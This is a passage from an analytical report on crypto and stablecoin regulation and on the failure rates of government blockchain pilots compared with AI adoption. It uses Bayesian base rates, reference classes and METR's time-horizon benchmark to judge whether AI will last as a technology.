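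Congress responded with the GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025. Stablecoin issuers must hold at least a dollar of cash or other safe, liquid assets for every dollar of stablecoins they have issued, and publish the make-up of their reserves every month. They may not pay interest to holders.

The GENIUS Act was still not in effect in early December 2026. *A Look Back at One Year of GENIUS Implementation*, an article from the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), says that five federal agencies have to write rules under it. The Block's *OCC races to finalize GENIUS Act stablecoin rules by November* (2026) reported that they missed the July 2026 deadline. The OCC, which supervises national banks, issued its main rule on 21 October. *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026) gives the effective date as 18 January 2027 and leaves money laundering and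 sanctions to a separate rule.

Congress had planned for delay. Cooley's *OCC Proposes Rule Establishing Regulatory Framework for Issuing Stablecoins* explains that the law takes effect 120 days after the final rules or on 18 January 2027, whichever comes first. The fixed date applies because 120 days after 21 October is 18 February. Without that date, the agencies could have postponed the law indefinitely by not finishing the rules.

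The state supervisors think the OCC's proposals were too weak on capital and consumer protection. They regulate some of the same issuers, so they have an interest in the outcome, but their criticism is specific enough to check once the regime is running. A wider bill on crypto-asset markets is still pending after losing a procedural vote in the Senate on 15 September, according to EconoTimes' *GENIUS Act Sets Jan. 18, 2027, Start for Payment Stablecoin Issuer Regime* (2026).

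### Activity rules and technology rules

Some of these rules govern an activity, such as holding customers' money or moving value, while others certify a technology or give it legal recognition. The activity rules would plausibly last longer, because people can keep holding and moving money after a particular technology falls out of use.

| Rule | What it governs | Position in late 2026 | Use | Known harm |
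|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York's BitLicense | Activity | In force | 25 firms after about five years, more since | Kept out FTX and Celsius, missed the Genesis failure |
| Malta's licensing law | Activity | Mostly replaced by MiCA | 13 Maltese firms with MiCA licences in May 2026 | Unclear |
| Malta's certification scheme | Technology | Authority continues with a wider role | Very few certificates | None known |
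| Wyoming's bank charter | Activity | In force | Four charters by the end of 2021 | Unclear |
| Liechtenstein's token law | Both | In force, partly replaced by MiCA | A small number of firms | Unclear |
| Money-laundering standards | Activity | In force | 41 of 138 countries largely or fully compliant | Did not prevent large thefts |
| MiCA | Activity | In force, transition over | 204 firms by May 2026 | Too late for the failures of 2022 |

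The BitLicense, the money-laundering standards and MiCA clearly pass the earlier test for a rule, because authorities still apply them to activities that matter. Liechtenstein's law passes narrowly, and Wyoming's charter is a borderline case because so few banks have used it. Malta's licensing law counts as replaced, although its successor serves the same purpose across a larger area. The certification scheme fails because hardly anyone used it. Three or four of the seven are therefore clear successes, a far better record than that of the pilots.

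Malta offers the best evidence for the hypothesis because its licensing law led into a working EU regime, while its certification scheme led to nothing similar. But that scheme is the only pure technology rule of the seven, so the evidence is thin.

Several cases count against the hypothesis. In Liechtenstein, the provisions on tokens outlasted much of the supervision of firms. Germany's 2021 law on electronic securities, which legally recognizes securities recorded on a blockchain, is also still in force. MiCA's category for currencies like Libra governs an activity that never began.

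Whether firms were required to have a licence may explain the pattern better. An exchange could not legally serve New Yorkers without a BitLicense, but nobody had to get a Maltese certificate. Wyoming's charter was also voluntary, since a crypto firm could operate without becoming a bank, and it attracted few users even though it governed an activity. If this is right, the number of licences mostly reflects how many firms wanted to stay in a market and is weak evidence of whether the rule was well designed.

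The distinction is also not clear-cut. The BitLicense and MiCA govern activities, but only those involving crypto-assets, so they are not technology-neutral. A technology-neutral rule would apply equally to a firm that kept customers' money in an ordinary database.

### What the central banks tested

Between 2016 and 2020, several central banks tested whether blockchain could improve the systems banks use to pay one another. The experiments had no public users, and the central banks usually didn't promise a service, so judging the projects only by whether anybody still uses them would be unfair. They can still be compared on what the central banks tested, what they found and what followed.

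**Canada's Jasper** began in 2016 as a joint project of the Bank of Canada, the national payments operator and several commercial banks. The first version used Ethereum, an open blockchain that the partners adapted for private use. It could handle about 14 payments a second, against a peak of around ten in the existing system, but every bank could see every payment. The second version hid payments from banks not involved in them. To do so, it relied on a "notary", run by the Bank of Canada, to check that nobody spent the same money twice, so the system again depended on one institution.

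The partners concluded in 2017 that a blockchain system for bank payments alone was unlikely to beat a centralised one. They saw more promise in linking payments to trades in shares and bonds, which they tested next. When Canada replaced its main interbank payment system in 2021, it chose a conventional design.

**Singapore's Ubin** ran from 2016 to 2020 and examined a harder version of the privacy problem. Suppose three banks each owe the next one $10 million, in a circle, and none has any cash. A central operator can see that the debts cancel out and settle all three at once. If a blockchain hides each bank's payments from the others, no bank can see the circle. In 2017 the Monetary Authority of Singapore and its partners built three prototypes that could settle such payments privately without a central operator. In 2019 Singapore and Canada linked their systems to make a payment between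 their currencies in which either both sides completed or neither did.

Ubin had a more lasting result than Jasper. In 2021 the banks DBS and JPMorgan and the state investor Temasek set up Partior, a company that uses a permissioned blockchain for interbank payments in different currencies and has since processed live transactions. This is a plausible use, because banks in several countries need a shared record and may not trust one of them to keep it. Singapore's own interbank payment system remains conventional.

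**Stella**, a joint project of the European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan, published its first results in 2017. The blockchain it tested could handle roughly the normal traffic of the two banks' payment systems, but it slowed down as more computers joined. Payments also stopped if the one computer that issued participants' credentials failed. The two banks judged the technology too immature to replace their systems. Later phases covered securities trades, cross-border payments and privacy.

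The European Central Bank moved to a new conventional payment system in March 2023 but continued to explore blockchain. In 2024 it ran trials in which 64 organisations settled about €1.6 billion in transactions. In July 2025 it approved Pontes, which would link outside blockchain platforms to its conventional payment system, and planned a pilot for the third quarter of 2026.

All three projects count as abandoned if judged as replacements for national payment systems, but they did well as research. The central banks tested the technology before committing to a new system, and they published their findings, including the disappointing ones. Australia's stock exchange committed first, announcing in 2017 that it would replace its settlement system with one based on blockchain. Five years later it stopped the project and wrote off about A$250 million.

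### Whether the rules lasted only because speculation did

These rules are still in force mostly because people are still gambling on crypto-assets, so their survival is little evidence that blockchain is useful. Casino licensing has also lasted for generations without showing that gambling is productive. Stablecoins are somewhat better evidence of usefulness, because people use them to send money abroad or to hold dollars when their own currency is losing value. But much of the demand for them still comes from people trading other crypto-assets. The survival of the rules therefore shouldn't raise anyone's estimate of how many government services need a blockchain.

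It does bear on a different forecast, which is whether a technology will create a need for policy. That need depends on how many people could lose money and how much. Suppose 100,000 residents each keep $2,000 with crypto exchanges, and there is a 5 per cent chance each year of a failure that destroys half of the money:

expected annual loss = 100,000 × $2,000 × 0.05 × 0.5 = $5 million

If licensing halves the chance of failure, it saves $2.5 million a year and is worth having if it costs less than that. The result is the same whether the customers are speculating or using a valuable new payment system, so a regulator can act without first settling whether the technology is valuable.

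Usefulness does affect how much harm a mistaken rule causes. If a rule drives out firms that only offer speculation, the public loses little, but if it drives out a cheaper way to send money abroad, the public could lose more than the rule saves. This is a reason to watch how long applications take, as Coinsource's wait of more than three years suggests.

Regulation can also make speculation look safer than it is. After FTX failed, the economists Stephen Cecchetti and Kim Schoenholtz argued that governments should "let crypto burn", because supervising it would give it legitimacy and draw more people in. In the example above, if licensing halved the chance of failure but also led residents to double their holdings, the expected loss would return to $5 million, erasing the benefit. Their argument is strongest against rules meant to attract an industry, such as Malta's, and weaker against rules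 on theft, fraud and missing reserves, because by 2014 large numbers of people had already handed their money to Mt. Gox, an exchange that no government had endorsed.

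## What the blockchain record says about AI's odds

The blockchain record is a reasonable guide to how many AI pilots governments will abandon, but a very poor guide to whether AI itself will last. Companies also abandon a large share of their AI pilots, yet AI has spread quickly through those same companies. Forecasters therefore need separate base rates for projects and technologies, and the blockchain record provides only the base rate for projects.

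### From scores to a base rate

The earlier scores give a separate base rate for each kind of government response. About 25 per cent of the pilots survived, with a plausible range of 11 to 59 per cent. Two strategies set a target for use, and neither is known to have met it. Three or four of the seven rules clearly succeeded. At the pilot survival rate, a ministry starting 20 AI pilots could expect about five to be running several years later, with a plausible range of two to twelve.

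The same ministry may also want to know whether AI will last as a technology. It is tempting to treat 270 blockchain projects as 270 tests of that question. But the projects shared one technology, one period of enthusiasm and much the same unsettled law, so their outcomes were bound to move together. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size, the number of unrelated cases that would carry as much information:

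effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

Here *n* is the number of projects and *ρ* is the correlation between the outcomes of any two of them, which is 0 if the outcomes are unrelated and 1 if the projects always succeed or fail together. At a correlation of 0.1, 270 projects provide about as much information as ten unrelated ones. At 0.5, they provide about as much as two, and so would a million projects.

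Nobody has measured the correlation between the outcomes of blockchain pilots. But when the outcome is whether the technology lasts, the correlation is 1 by definition, because all the projects used the same technology, so blockchain counts as a single case. If a forecaster knew of ten earlier technologies and two had lasted, adding blockchain as a failure would lower the base rate from 20 per cent to about 18 per cent.

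Blockchain is a single case, and even it is hard to judge, because the technology disappointed as a tool for public services but left regulators with a large crypto-asset market to deal with.

### AI and blockchain in the same database

Public Sector Tech Watch, a European observatory, offers the most direct comparison because it classifies AI and blockchain projects under one scheme. In May 2024, Brizuela and colleagues found that 40 per cent of its 1,295 AI cases had been implemented, compared with 17 per cent of its 270 blockchain cases. Pilots accounted for 42 per cent of the AI cases and 64 per cent of the blockchain cases.

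If both sets were random samples, the 23-percentage-point gap would have a margin of error of about five points, so chance would not explain it. But the sample is not representative, so Brizuela and colleagues warn against comparing technologies. For example, press coverage would probably have led the compilers to a town that tried blockchain in 2018, while a tax office that used machine learning to sort forms might never have mentioned it.

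The AI label is also much broader than the blockchain label. Half of the AI cases use machine learning, in which software finds patterns in data, but about a fifth use automated reasoning and another fifth use planning and scheduling, both decades-old fields. Post offices had software that could read handwritten addresses in the 1990s. The comparison is therefore between many AI methods, some of them mature, and blockchain, a single and fairly new technique.

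Excluding projects that span several countries would leave the gap in implementation rates between blockchain and AI almost unchanged. Such projects are slow to launch, and 79 per cent of those in the database are pilots. They make up 20 per cent of the blockchain cases and 8 per cent of the AI cases. Even if none of them had been implemented, the implemented share of the remaining projects would be 21 per cent for blockchain and 43 per cent for AI.

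Unlisted closures would not easily remove the gap either. AI's share would fall to 17 per cent only if the compilers had missed about 1,750 AI projects that ended and no blockchain projects.

The age of the projects matters more, because a pilot needs time to become a service. Suppose that, whatever the technology, 50 per cent of projects begun before 2020 have reached implementation and 10 per cent of later ones have. If three-quarters of the AI projects began before 2020, 40 per cent of all AI projects would have reached implementation. If only 17.5 per cent of the blockchain projects began before 2020, the implementation rate for blockchain would be 17 per cent. These two implementation rates match those in the database, even though the example assumes that AI and blockchain projects of the same age are equally likely to have reached implementation.

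The real ages do not fit the example, because only about 650 of the database's 1,617 cases began before 2020. Even if all of those were AI projects, they would make up only half of the AI cases, and AI's share in the example would fall from 40 per cent to 30. Age therefore probably explains only part of the gap. Anyone with the case list could improve this estimate by comparing projects that began in the same year.

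AI's share was also fairly stable as the collection grew. It was more than 30 per cent in the 2022 collection, according to the first report by Brizuela and colleagues, and 38 per cent in slides by Rodriguez Muller (2023). The slides list only 4 per cent of AI cases as no longer in use. That figure is suspiciously low, which suggests the compilers missed closures of AI projects, as they did with blockchain.

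On balance, European governments seem to have put AI, broadly defined, into routine use more often than blockchain. This is useful evidence about image recognition, prediction and older chatbots, but it doesn't necessarily apply to newer systems.

### Generative AI's 23 cases

Much of the current debate concerns generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or computer code. The May 2024 data included 23 such cases, of which four (17 per cent) had reached implementation. The share was the same for blockchain, and a sceptic could easily cite that as evidence against generative AI.

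The blockchain sample is too small for a firm comparison with AI. The 95 per cent confidence interval for its success rate, calculated with Wilson's method, is about 7 to 37 per cent. One more success would have raised the rate to 22 per cent and shifted the interval to about 10 to 42 per cent, which includes the 40 per cent for AI as a whole.

The generative AI projects were also very young. Nineteen of the 23 had begun in 2023 or 2024, so they were at most 17 months old when Brizuela and colleagues collected their figures, while many of the blockchain projects had been going for five years or more. A fair comparison would use the share of blockchain projects that reached implementation within 17 months, but nobody seems to have published it. If that share was 5 per cent, generative AI projects were reaching implementation at more than three times the rate of blockchain projects at the same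 age. If it was 17 per cent, there was no difference.

A researcher could now make a better comparison:

1. Take the blockchain projects that began in 2017 and the generative AI projects that began in 2023.
2. Find out what each project's status was exactly three years after it started.
3. Count it as a success only if people were using it routinely and it still ran on the original technology.
4. Compare the two shares, with an interval for each.

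More cases are available now than in 2024. The Joint Research Centre's *Analysis of the generative AI landscape in the European public sector* (2026) contains 61 generative AI cases from 2022 to 2024, and by June 2026 the observatory was tracking more than 200, according to AI Watch (2026). Regione Puglia's *Published a report on the use of Generative AI* notes that most uses were still pilots or exploratory work in 2025. *Advancing AI adoption in EU public administrations* (Tangi, Rodriguez Müller and colleagues, 2026) still urged governments to move AI from pilots into everyday operations.

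Growth in the number of cases is a poor guide to which technology will last. Between May 2024 and the copy of the database that Arias Sierra used in March 2026, AI cases grew by 39 per cent, from 1,295 to 1,805. Blockchain cases grew by 28 per cent over the same period, even though the excitement about blockchain had passed long before.

Counting official projects also misses much of the use of generative AI. Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues (2026) found in *The adoption of Generative AI in EU public administrations* that civil servants were using commercial tools on their own initiative to draft, summarise, write code and analyse information. Some worried about unreliable answers and losing skills, but this use still shows demand that does not depend on grants or ministerial speeches. Blockchain had no real equivalent, because a shared record is of little use until other organisations join,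 whereas an official can try a chatbot alone in an afternoon.

### How often other projects fail

The blockchain failure rate needs a baseline. If three-quarters of all government software trials failed, blockchain's record would not be unusual.

The best-known figures on ordinary IT, from the consultancy Standish Group, measure something different. Standish examined 3,555 large software projects in government and business from 2003 to 2012. It classed 41 per cent as failures, meaning the organisation abandoned them or started over, and 6 per cent as successes. Most of the rest ran late, cost too much or delivered less than promised. Standish does not publish its underlying data, so outsiders can't check the classification.

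Bent Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier studied 1,471 IT projects, most of them in public agencies, and reported in 2011 that costs overran by 27 per cent on average. For one project in six, the overrun averaged 200 per cent. But a project can overrun without being abandoned, and a tax system that costs three times its budget may still serve every taxpayer for 20 years. An agency usually commits to a large project before it starts, whereas it may run a pilot to decide whether to go on. Agencies therefore normally abandon pilots more often than large projects, although these studies don't show how large the difference should be.

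Company AI pilots are closer to the blockchain trials, and several recent surveys cover them. The most useful is S&P Global's *Generative AI shows rapid growth but yields mixed results* (2025), which draws on about 1,000 respondents in late 2024. On average, they estimated that 46 per cent of their organisation's AI proofs of concept ended before production. This measure resembles the test for abandoned blockchain pilots, except that it leaves out services that launched and later closed.

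The most widely quoted figure is much higher. *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025) reported a 95 per cent failure rate for companies' generative AI tools. It drew on interviews with representatives of 52 organisations, a survey of 153 senior leaders and a review of more than 300 public projects. It found that 60 per cent of organisations had investigated a tool built for a particular task, 20 per cent had piloted one and 5 per cent had succeeded.

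The 95 per cent therefore includes organisations that never ran a pilot. Among those that did, a quarter succeeded. Success also required users or executives to notice a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit, so a tool that people used every day for a modest benefit could count as a failure. If the 5 per cent refers to the 52 organisations interviewed, it means about three of them. BigDATAwire criticises the unexplained calculation and the strict definition of success, and mentions concerns about the project's commercial ties.

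In the same research, Challapally and colleagues got a much better result for general chatbots such as ChatGPT, though only the bad result became famous. Half of the organisations had piloted a chatbot and 40 per cent had implemented one, a success rate of four in five.

Three surveys from 2026 use still other definitions. Deloitte's *State of AI in the Enterprise* (2026) covers more than 3,200 business and IT leaders, and Madrona's *Harnessing Enterprise Value* (2026) comes from an investor in technology companies. Carrier Management (2026) reports a survey of 639 AI leaders by Domino Data Lab, which sells a platform for building AI applications.

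| Source | What counts as failure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| S&P Global | A proof of concept ended before production | 46% of projects at the average organisation |
| Challapally and colleagues | A task-specific tool had no marked, lasting effect | 75% of organisations that ran a pilot |
| Deloitte | An experiment had not reached production | More than 60% of experiments, at about three-quarters of firms |
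| Madrona | A pilot did not reach production within the past year | More than half of pilots, at 83% of firms |
| Carrier Management | Returns did not outpace investment | 57% of firms |

Deloitte and Madrona count pilots that are still running as failures, which makes the results look worse than they are. Domino asked about financial returns, and a firm can be disappointed with those while still using all its AI systems. Because the five results measure different things, their average would be meaningless.

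Another common claim is that 80 per cent of AI projects fail, twice the rate for other IT projects. State of AI's *AI failure pattern library* attributes this to the research organisation RAND. However, RAND's 2024 report was repeating other people's estimates, and its own research consisted of interviews with 65 data scientists and engineers. The claim also lacks a clear definition of failure and should not be used as a base rate.

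The S&P Global survey shows why a high failure rate can mislead. The share of companies abandoning most of their AI projects before production rose from 17 to 42 per cent in a year. Over the same year, the share of AI-investing organisations with generative AI in use rose from 41 to 60 per cent, well above the 47 per cent that organisations had predicted. Both shares probably rose because trying an idea had become cheap, so companies could start many projects and keep only the best few.

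Wide use does not prove that generative AI is worth its cost. In the same survey, 46 per cent of organisations using it saw no strong benefit for any of seven business objectives, such as revenue or customer satisfaction. The share reporting any positive effect on revenue growth fell from 81 to 76 per cent. Still, blockchain never spread this widely, as the 7 per cent in Gartner's 2019 survey showed.

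### How much a high failure rate should change a forecast

Bayes' rule is a formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. Imagine 100 technologies that each set off a wave of pilots, and suppose that 20 of them lasted. Few pilots reached implementation in 14 of those 20 cases, or 70 per cent. The same happened with 72 of the 80 technologies that faded, or 90 per cent. A forecaster who sees low implementation is therefore looking at one of 86 technologies, of which 14 lasted:

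probability of lasting = (0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.14 / 0.86 ≈ 16 per cent

The forecast falls from 20 to 16 per cent. All three inputs are illustrative, since nobody has compiled early implementation rates for 100 technologies, but the change would generally be small because failed pilots are common whether or not a technology lasts.

The likelihood ratio expresses this as the probability of the evidence if a claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. Here it is 0.7 / 0.9, or 0.78. A ratio of 1 would leave the forecast unchanged. Low implementation would be stronger evidence if only 40 per cent of lasting technologies had gone through it, and the forecast would then fall to 10 per cent.

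High implementation is more informative in this example. It occurred with 30 per cent of the technologies that lasted and 10 per cent of those that faded, a ratio of 3, which would raise the forecast from 20 to 43 per cent. The 40 per cent for AI in the European database might count as high, but a forecaster would have to set the threshold before looking at the figure. It would also be evidence about AI in the broad sense, and there was never any doubt that most of that would last.

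The worst mistake would be to apply the ratio once for each failed project. Treating ten failures as independent evidence would cut the forecast from 20 to 2 per cent, and a few hundred would cut it to almost zero. That reasoning would rule out any technology after a few dozen bad pilot projects, but nearly every successful technology has had that many.

### Choosing a wider reference class

The 20 per cent starting point matters far more than the evidence about pilots, and it is only an assumption in the example. A forecaster can replace it with a base rate from a wider set of technologies, but then has to decide which ones to include.

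One possible comparison group is technologies that governments planned for or funded. Online public services, cloud computing and satellite navigation have lasted. Supersonic airliners stopped flying passengers in 2003, Japan's "fifth-generation" computer project of the 1980s never produced the intended machines, and hydrogen cars remain rare despite a $1.2 billion US programme announced in 2003. Three of the six therefore lasted, or 50 per cent, with an interval of about 19 to 81 per cent. The selection is a bigger problem than the interval, because these are just well-known examples and a different set could give 20 or 80 per cent.

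Quantum technology and virtual worlds are too recent to score, and leaving them out skews the class towards older technologies. The EU launched a ten-year, €1 billion quantum technology programme in 2018 and published a strategy for virtual worlds in 2023. Arias Sierra counted 17 quantum computing cases and 12 on virtual worlds in the European database as of March 2026.

A larger class comes from Gartner's annual "hype cycle" chart, which shows new technologies rising to a "peak of inflated expectations", falling into a "trough of disillusionment" and then climbing to a plateau of ordinary use. On this chart, disappointment is a stage on the way to success, but most technologies do not appear to follow that path.

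The Economist estimated in 2024 that only about a fifth of breakthrough technologies go through the full sequence of excitement, disappointment and wide adoption. Some succeed without a slump. Of those that do slump, about six in ten never recover. The investor Michael Mullany had earlier reviewed Gartner's charts from 2000 to 2016 and found more than 50 technologies that appeared in only one year. He judged that 20 per cent of the technologies Gartner tracked for several years became obsolete before reaching the mainstream.

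A forecaster could take a base rate of 20, 40 or as much as 80 per cent from these findings, depending on whether they count technologies that completed the whole cycle, recovered from the trough or merely avoided becoming obsolete. All of these figures rest on judgement, because Gartner's analysts decide where to place each technology, and anyone tracking the technologies they rename or drop from one year to the next has to guess what became of them.

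AI's own past seems a natural reference class, with only two clear cases. Booms in AI research ended with sharp funding cuts in the 1970s and around 1990, so a forecaster could say that neither lasted. The second boom was built on programs that follow rules written by experts. S&P Global found that 54 per cent of organisations investing in AI were using systems based on predefined rules, so the general approach outlived the investment boom.

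General-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and the computer all lasted, but they are a poor reference class for estimating AI's odds. Economists gave them that name because they spread so widely, so the class has a base rate of 100 per cent by definition.

The table applies the same evidence of low implementation, with its likelihood ratio of 0.78, to several starting points.

| Reference class | Base rate | After low implementation |
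|---|---|---|
| Technologies that went through the whole hype cycle | 20% | 16% |
| Technologies that recovered from the trough | 40% | 34% |
| Six technologies that governments backed | 50% | 44% |
| Technologies tracked for several years that did not become obsolete | up to 80% | up to 76% |

Changing the reference class moves the forecast by as much as 60 percentage points, while the evidence about pilots moves it by four to six. Analysts should therefore spend most of their time choosing the reference class and publish forecasts for more than one.

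Forecasters should choose a reference class based on what is known about the technology at the time, so the choice need not be arbitrary. In 2015 they could reasonably have put blockchain and AI in the same class of promising technologies, and the World Economic Forum's panel was about equally confident in both. By late 2024 most organisations investing in AI were using generative AI, and Deloitte later found that the share of workers with approved AI tools had risen in a year from under 40 to about 60 per cent. A better class for AI in 2026 would be technologies that had already spread this far within a few years of their launch. Nobody seems to have compiled such a class, but it would not include blockchain in government.

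Blockchain is still a useful comparison for a single AI pilot, because the obstacles that stopped many blockchain trials, such as old laws, reluctant partners and missing budgets, can also stop an AI project. A ministry with 20 AI pilots could use the 75 per cent abandonment rate for blockchain and S&P Global's 46 per cent rate for company AI projects as a range, and plan for between five and eleven pilots to continue.

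## Evidence that separates a lasting capability from hype

In the worked example, the failure of most pilots moved the forecast only from 20 to 16 per cent. Better evidence would be common when a technology lasts and rare when it fades. Officials can look for such evidence with six tests that don't require knowing whether the technology will last. As a tool for government, blockchain had failed most of these tests by 2019. AI passes most of them in late 2026, although its results are much weaker on work that requires judgement, and it has had little visible effect on the economy as a whole so far.

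### Six tests

| Test | What counts as a pass | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Does it beat the best existing alternative? | A better result on a measured task than the tool people would otherwise use | The developer picks a weak alternative |
| Do outsiders get the same result? | People with no stake in the product repeat the measurement | Outsiders see only what the developer lets them see |
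| Is the measure improving? | Repeated measurements show steady gains over several years | Developers raise the score without improving the product |
| Is the cost per task falling? | A finished task costs less, including the cost of checking it | The seller charges less than its own costs |
| Does use continue without grants? | People go on using it after public money ends | Speculators or investors take the place of the grant |
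| Can one user benefit before others join? | A single person or office gains from the first day | Some networks need many users and still last, as the telephone did |

The comparison with existing tools matters most, because a technology can work perfectly in a demonstration and still not be worth buying. Suppose a town moves its building permits to a blockchain and the average wait falls from 20 days to 8. If an online form and an ordinary database would have cut the wait to 7, the town has gained nothing from the blockchain.

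### Blockchain's results by 2019

Bitcoin did something new by letting strangers pay one another electronically without a bank. For most government jobs, however, an alternative already existed and usually looked better, as the Bank of Canada found with payments between banks. Several organisations published flowcharts to help others decide whether they needed a blockchain. According to FinDev Gateway's *Closing the “Blockchain for Development” Evidence Gap* (2018), these generally pointed to a simpler, central database.

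Outsiders struggled to check the benefits that blockchain firms claimed. In 2018 John Burg, Christine Murphy and Jean Paul Pétraud, who work in aid evaluation, searched the internet for uses of blockchain in international development and found 43, many with grand claims about results. According to *Blockchain Use Case Failure* (Vota, 2018), the three found no documentation of those results and none of the practical lessons available for other technologies in aid work. They then contacted several blockchain firms by email, by phone and in person, and none would share data on its results.

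The search found no documented results from the 43 projects, but this does not show that they had failed. Burg wrote under Vota's article that he and his colleagues "did not debunk anything", and another reader thought the headline should have said that nobody had measured any impact. A third complained that Vota had not named the projects, which made the search hard to repeat. But firms normally publicise good results, so the lack of them is still evidence against the technology. Suppose a useful technology has one chance in five of producing no documented result in 43 projects, and a useless one has four chances in five. The likelihood ratio is then 0.25, which would cut a 20 per cent forecast that the technology is useful to about 6 per cent.

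The World Food Programme's system, one of the best-known aid projects, also had little need for a blockchain. According to Vota, the writer David Gerard found only one organisation on it, which made it much like a database with four copies.

Progress was slow too. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance (2017) drew on data from over 200 companies, central banks and public bodies, and found that the technology was immature, often not in use at all, and held back by limits on scale and problems with privacy. Two years later, Ruoti and colleagues still listed scale among the main challenges. Bitcoin could process about seven transactions a second, roughly the same as several years earlier. Its fees did not fall steadily either. They depended mainly on how crowded the network was, and the average fee rose above $50 in December 2017 and fell below a dollar the next year.

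Crypto-assets passed the test of being used without grants. In December 2018 the Cambridge centre counted at least 35 million verified users, and no government was paying them to participate. But many were speculating, so their numbers were little evidence that blockchain would be useful in government. Government pilots more often depended on a department continuing to pay for them.

Shared ledgers also did little for whoever joined first. Estonia's system for protecting records, which lasted, was an exception because one agency could use it to detect tampering even if no other agency used it.

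An official in 2019 could have learned a lot from a blockchain proposal by separating the technology's properties from the outcomes people hoped for. Ruoti and colleagues counted 14 technical properties in the industry documents they analysed, such as a record that users can add to but not erase. They also counted 12 hoped-for outcomes, such as wider public participation or resistance to censorship, which depended on the design of a much larger system. Many documents mixed the two, and several contained errors, such as the claim that a cryptographic signature keeps a message secret. The official could have set aside the hoped-for outcomes and asked whether the technical properties alone justified the purchase.

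The tests fit blockchain's history fairly well, since crypto-assets survived and most government blockchain projects did not. Some of that fit comes from hindsight, because anyone choosing tests in 2026 knows how blockchain turned out and will tend to choose tests that it failed. AI is a fairer trial of the tests because its outcome is still partly open.

### Viable, valuable and vital

The OECD had a simpler test for buyers. Deloitte had devised it for AI and similar technologies, and Lindman and colleagues adapted it for blockchain in 2020. It has three levels:

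1. **Viable.** The service can work on a blockchain.
2. **Valuable.** The blockchain brings a clear benefit.
3. **Vital.** The service could not work without a blockchain.

The OECD advised that governments should generally pursue blockchain only when a project met all three conditions. Many early projects met only the first, because their organisers mainly wanted to learn how the technology worked. Lindman and colleagues judged blockchain vital in Estonia for proving that nobody had altered a record, but agencies there chose conventional systems for many other needs.

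Requiring a technology to be vital would, taken literally, rule out most useful inventions. Nobody needs a spreadsheet to add up a budget, but doing it by hand takes longer. The requirement makes more sense for blockchain, which is usually harder to run and change than the database it would replace. A buyer considering AI would do better to compare its cost and quality with those of the present method. A council that sends 10,000 letters a year in other languages could hire translators for all of them, so AI is not vital, but it might still be well worth having.

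Lindman and colleagues also explained why blockchain was not a general tool like AI. In principle, people could try AI on any task worth automating, but a blockchain was useful only if a service needed transparency, a permanent record or some similar feature. AI already had several uses whose merits nobody disputed, while for blockchain, they wrote, "the jury is still out". They added that publicity and funding are easy to measure but poor guides to what a technology can do. They wrote this two years before ChatGPT appeared, so officials could have seen a difference between the two technologies without hindsight.

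### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI systems, publishes the best-known independent measure of AI progress. It is called the time horizon, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method:

1. Skilled people attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR records how long they take.
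2. An AI agent, which is a model with access to tools, attempts each task six times.
3. METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the time the task takes a person.
4. The time at which the curve crosses 50 per cent is the model's time horizon.

The curve has this form, where *k* controls how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (task length / time horizon)^*k*)

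If a model has a time horizon of four hours and *k* is 1, it has an 80 per cent chance of completing a one-hour task and a 20 per cent chance of completing a 16-hour task. The hours measure how hard a task is for a person, and the agent usually works several times faster. These chances are averages, and results vary a lot between tasks of similar length. GPT-5, a 2025 model, had a time horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of roughly that length, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

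The measure has risen very quickly. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a forecast from early 2026, when the longest time horizon was about five hours. The forecaster's median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a range of about 15 to 40. The next model in the same series, released two and a half months after its predecessor, reached about 12 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that by November the best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. That is around the top of the forecaster's range.

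Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the time horizon has doubled every 129 days since 2023, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 104 to 158 days. At that rate, the time horizon grows about sevenfold in a year, or between about five- and elevenfold across the interval.

METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders can check its work. Burg and his colleagues could not do this with the aid projects. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human task times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent. The time horizons themselves were much less certain, because a consistent error as large as the usual difference between people could make them 2.3 times too long or too short.

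Equal steps on METR's chart may not be equal gains in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that tasks that take people two minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no available score measures AI ability on a scale where each extra point means the same improvement. If so, such a chart can't show whether ability is growing exponentially, though it would still show that AI can now do tasks it recently could not.

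AI performance is hardest to measure on long tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) introduced a version of the test with 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them. METR later warned that results above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks. In November it added longer and more open-ended tasks, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) noted the growing difficulty of measurement in their update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

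The best model also depends on the task. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 on an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many tests. In software engineering alone, Fable led by 167 to 164. The software engineering scores are more relevant to a department buying a coding tool.

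### Proofs that a computer can check

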